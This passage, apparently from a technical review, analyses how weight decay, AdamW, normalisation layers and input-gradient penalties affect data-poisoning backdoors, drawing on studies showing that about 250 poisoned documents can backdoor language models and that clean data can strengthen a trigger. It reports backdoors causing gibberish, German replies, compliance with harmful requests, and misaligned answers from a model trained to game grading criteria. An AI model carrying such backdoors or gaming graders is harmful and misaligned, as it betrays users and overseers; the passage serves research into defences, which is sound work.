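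The two penalties should also differ when only part of the trigger is visible. The pixels of a patch always appear together in the poisoned images, like the two words in the earlier lasso example. L2 therefore gives them equal weights, while L1 can put all the weight on any one of them. Granziol and Flynn tested partial triggers on a regression model of handwritten digits, after adding a 2×2 square to 10% of the training images. Their solution split weight evenly between identical features, as a very weak L2 penalty would.

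| Trigger pixels shown | Test images that the trigger misled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Which of the trigger's four pixels were visible made almost no difference. Under an L1 penalty, it could determine whether the backdoor worked. If all the weight were on one pixel, showing that pixel alone would set off the backdoor, and covering it would disable the trigger even with the other three visible.

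## Weight decay in neural networks and language models

The L2 stability bound requires a convex training objective, and the objective of a neural network isn't convex. A network passes its input through several layers whose weights multiply each other, which can make the objective curve downwards. Developers usually apply the L2 penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

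### What the stability bound loses

The smallest example has one feature and two weights in a row, so the score is uvx. With the squared loss from the earlier one-feature model, the learner minimises, up to a constant,

½(uv − a)² + ½λ(u² + v²).

At u = v = 0, the curvature in the direction where both weights rise together is λ − a. With a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 this is −0.4, so the objective is not convex even with the penalty. It has two minima, at u = v = 0.63 and u = v = −0.63. They produce the same scores but lie 1.8 apart, and a tiny change in the data or the starting weights can decide which one training reaches. In a larger network, separate minima can also correspond to different functions, and an attacker may need only a few points to steer training towards a harmful one.

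An L2 penalty on the two weights also acts as an L1 penalty on their product. For a given product w = uv, the penalty is smallest when u and v are equal in magnitude, and it then equals λ|w|. Both minima therefore give uv = 0.4, the lasso's answer. If every feature had its own pair of weights, weight decay would reproduce the lasso exactly, including its threshold and its instability when two features carry the same information. Ordinary networks mix features between layers, so the match is not exact, but an L2 penalty on a network's weights still need not be an L2 penalty on the function it computes.

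Training is differentially private for any network, even when the loss is not convex, if the learner clips each example's gradient to a fixed length and adds random noise at every step. The limit described for the private lasso then applies, and it weakens just as quickly with each additional poisoned point.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the output of the previous layer to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights of that layer by the same positive number therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so weight decay cannot limit what these weights compute. The penalised objective may not have a minimum, because shrinking these weights towards zero always lowers the penalty and never changes the loss.

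Decay instead affects how fast the weights change direction. Halving the length of the weight vector w doubles the gradient, and a step of a given size turns a vector half as long about twice as far, so a gradient step turns the weights about four times as far. In effect, the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, becomes η/‖w‖².

Gradient steps are at right angles to w, so they lengthen it, while decay shortens it. With plain gradient descent, the two effects balance when the direction of w turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this angle is about 0.6 degrees. Raising λ tenfold increases the angle to 1.8 degrees, so each batch, including any that contains poisoned examples, turns the weights further.

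Stronger decay also makes the network forget faster, because an update's direct contribution to the weights is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every later step. That contribution halves in about 14,000 steps at the smaller λ and 1,400 at the larger one. The effect of poison that appears only early in training may therefore fade, but poison spread through the whole dataset keeps producing new updates. The faster turning may be one reason why Granziol and Flynn saw backdoor success tend to rise with weight decay in a deep network, although their linear model provides another possible reason.

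The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay still limits the size of its scores. This layer resembles the linear classifiers of earlier sections, except that poison can also change its input features.

### L2 penalties and AdamW

With plain gradient descent, adding an L2 penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly are the same operation. They differ under Adam, a popular training method that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate s of that gradient's typical size. If g is the current gradient of the loss for a weight w, the two updates, leaving out momentum, are

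- L2 penalty inside Adam: w ← w − η(g + λw)/s
- decoupled weight decay (AdamW): w ← w − η(g/s + λw).

Training settles when the average update to each weight is zero. With the L2 penalty, this happens when g = −λw, where g is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weight w. With AdamW, it happens when g is roughly −λsw, where s is the typical size of that weight's gradients, so each weight in effect has its own penalty strength, λs. A weight with typical gradients of 0.01 therefore has a hundredth of the effective penalty of a weight with typical gradients of 1.

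Weights that respond only to a rare trigger tend to have small gradients on most steps, so AdamW would penalise them least. In linear models, L2 gave its best protection against this kind of weight. The calculation is approximate, because s changes during training and large models are rarely trained to convergence, but it is a reason not to assume that results for L2 carry over to AdamW, the usual choice for language models.

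### Small networks with a learned penalty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated their 2023 image experiments on networks with two hidden layers, using the same three tasks and up to 35% poison. The networks had 25,393 parameters for the digits and clothing, and 198,785 for the photographs. The defender used the minimax method described earlier to learn either a single λ or one for each layer. A network's result depends on its random starting weights, so the attacker drew new ones each time it moved the poisoned points, to make the poison work from any starting point.

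The pattern was the same as for logistic regression with both L1 and L2, except that a large fixed λ kept the error quite stable under attack, and a learned λ gave a lower error on clean data than no penalty or a large fixed λ.

The penalties reduced the damage more in neural networks than in logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attributed this to the networks' greater flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to distort the decision boundary when the weights are not penalised.

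When each layer had its own λ, those of the second hidden layer and the output layer initially rose faster than the first layer's. From about 20% poison, the first layer's λ began to catch up on the clothing and photograph datasets. The researchers concluded that later layers may be more vulnerable, and that a very strong attack affects all layers.

That conclusion is less certain because the hidden units use an activation function under which doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the scores unchanged, once the offsets are adjusted to match. If the offsets are not penalised, a fully trained network can shift weight from a heavily penalised layer to a lightly penalised one without losing accuracy. Only the product of the three λ values then matters, for L1 as well as L2. This would explain why using one λ gave very similar errors to using three, and it means that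 a high λ in a layer need not indicate greater damage there. However, training stopped after 700 or 800 steps, so the separate values may still have had some effect.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and a language model with 13 billion parameters is about 65,000 times as large as the bigger one. The experiments also used full-batch gradient descent and fully connected layers without normalisation, so the complications described above did not arise.

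### Penalising sensitivity to the input

A penalty on the function rather than the weights still works in a network with normalisation layers. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* adds a penalty of ½γ times the average squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how much a small change in an image would change the loss. A backdoor makes the model very sensitive to a few pixels, so the penalty should discourage backdoors.

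For a linear model with the squared loss, the gradient is (f(x) − y)w, and the penalty acts as extra ridge. The paper describes the extra strength as a constant multiple of γ. Solving for the minimum without any other penalty gives a more exact value,

γE/(1 + γ‖w‖²),

where E is the mean squared error on the training set. The extra strength therefore disappears as the model fits its training data perfectly. Deep networks often come close to a perfect fit, including on the poisoned examples.

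With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty, unlike ridge, suppresses rapid changes in the prediction most strongly, much as a wider kernel does. The paper argues that the wider kernel also makes it harder for a triggered input to count as a near copy of a planted point, the case where backdoors were hardest to detect. This reasoning appears to be backwards, because a given distance is smaller relative to a wider kernel, so any protection must come from the smoother predictions.

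As described earlier, this penalty weakened a backdoor but reduced accuracy in tests of a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour images. Random crops and flips of the training images did little on their own to stop the backdoor. Combined with the gradient penalty, they forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data.

Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 raised both training accuracy and backdoor success. This could be because the penalty weakens as the fit improves. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists longer training as a way to improve the trade-off between safety and accuracy. That claim is compatible with the result only if accuracy recovers by more than the backdoor does.

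### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models learn from far more data than these image networks, and the poisoned share can be very small. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, the amount considered optimal for its size. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The training sets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

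With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in every model, but with 100 it failed. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, rose by 50 after the trigger, and the increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

This result is hard to explain with a fixed L2 penalty. Under the saturation law for kernel ridge regression, a backdoor has half its maximum effect when the poisoning fraction equals λ/κ. For 250 documents to reach that point in both models, λ/κ would have to be about 22 times smaller in the larger one. A cleaner comparison holds model size fixed. Going from half to double the usual data should quadruple the number of poisoned documents needed, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both cases.

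The law describes a model trained to its minimum, while these models saw each document roughly once. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, and denser packing gives fewer updates for the same number of examples. They left investigation of this explanation to future work.

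The study did not compare weight-decay settings. The Pythia runs kept the optimiser settings of the original training, apart from some changes to the learning rate, so whatever decay those settings included did not prevent the backdoor. The runs do not show whether a much stronger decay would prevent it, and such a decay might also harm the model's general performance.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. Weight decay may contribute to this, but the gradients from the clean text also do, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

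The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular use. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success of a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests.

### General damage from poisoned pre-training

Random corruption of the training text lowers the general quality of the model. Under the influence formula, a small poisoning fraction ε should move the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Because the gradient of the loss is zero at a smooth minimum, the loss should rise in proportion to ε², so halving the poisoning fraction should cut the increase in loss to a quarter.

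Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that language models did not follow this rule. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly in proportion to a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

An L2 penalty alone would not produce such a power, because in a smooth convex model it gives only whole-number powers of ε. The penalty guarantees the curvature that the ε² argument needs. It also moves the trained weights from the point of lowest clean loss to one where that loss is no longer flat, which adds a term proportional to ε.

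Halder and colleagues obtained fractional powers by analysing a linear regression in which a few clean examples have extremely large values. The learner clips large values at a cut-off τ. A higher cut-off keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but gives poisoned examples more influence. The best cut-off depends on ε, and the resulting damage depends on the amount of data per feature.

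If the chance that a clean value exceeds t falls as 1/t², the damage is proportional to ε when there is plenty of data per feature, and to √ε when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Reducing ε tenfold then cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second, compared with 100 under the ε² rule. With few clean examples per feature, a single poisoned point can determine a weight, so reducing ε lowers the number of corrupted weights but not the error in each one.

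The main results set the ridge penalty to zero. A further result shows that, for a fixed λ and a fixed ratio of features to examples, the damage from poison is still proportional to ετ², and the penalty only lowers the constant of proportionality. With as many features as examples, and for a feature that only one poisoned point touches, that constant contains the factor 1/(1 + λ)². This reduces the damage to 83% of its unpenalised value at λ = 0.1 and to 25% at λ = 1.

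Stopping training early can give some of the protection of an L2 penalty. After training for time T (the number of steps times the learning rate), gradient descent has learned a share 1 − exp(−cT) of the weight along an axis with curvature c. Ridge keeps a share c/(c + λ). When c is small, these shares are close to cT and c/λ, so stopping at time T resembles an L2 penalty with λ = 1/T. Longer training removes this protection from the low-curvature directions that a backdoor can use.

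Halder and colleagues used a similar argument to connect their theory to language models, with training time as the cut-off. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model supported their assumption that very low curvatures are common. They present the connection as a hypothesis, and their language-model experiments concern general damage, not backdoors.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

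Adding clean data usually dilutes poison, but it sometimes makes a backdoor possible. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 number sequences. Another copy of the model had written the sequences while instructed to answer in German, and every prompt contained the same name, which served as the trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 similar sequences produced without the name or the instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name and never when it did not. Training on the poisoned sequences alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

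The same pattern appeared for more harmful behaviour. A model fine-tuned only on examples of gaming grading criteria, under a prompt that asked for this, gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training set. In a small digit classifier, clean examples of the poisoned digits raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean examples of those other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which digits the clean examples showed.

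Clarke and colleagues explained this with a ridge model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always appear together, like the two halves of the company name in the lasso example, and the penalty determines how the behaviour is divided between them. The task feature is much larger, so it needs a smaller weight, and the penalty assigns more of the behaviour to it. The model therefore associates the behaviour with the task, and ordinary questions containing the trigger do not produce the behaviour. Clean examples of the task rule out that association, so the model associates the behaviour with the trigger instead.

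With m poisoned examples and N closely matching clean ones, the trigger produces a share

1/(1 + B/m + B/(A + N))

of the full behaviour. A and B are the penalties on the task and trigger weights, and the paper uses A = 50 and B = 1,500 as an illustration. These penalties count against the sum of the losses. The notation used in earlier sections counts λ against the average loss, which makes A and B grow with the size of the training set. For m = 5,000, the choice matters a great deal:

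| Clean examples added | Effect with A and B fixed | Effect with λ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 13% |

With λ fixed, clean data first exposes the trigger and then dilutes it, as the saturation law predicts. The experiment with 5,000 poisoned sequences looks more like the middle column. A stronger penalty would still help in this model, since multiplying A and B by ten cuts the effect in the last row of the middle column from 76% to 24%.

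The ridge penalty in this explanation represents the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model, not weight decay. Nearly all the language-model runs used AdamW with no weight decay. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW on a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the German backdoor never appeared. The ridge model does not explain this difference between optimisers, or why Gemma learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

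These results can be reconciled with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data made little difference. For every poisoned request with the trigger, their fine-tuning sets contained one harmful request without it, paired with a refusal, so the contrast that exposes the trigger was present from the start. The data they added were ordinary harmless instructions.
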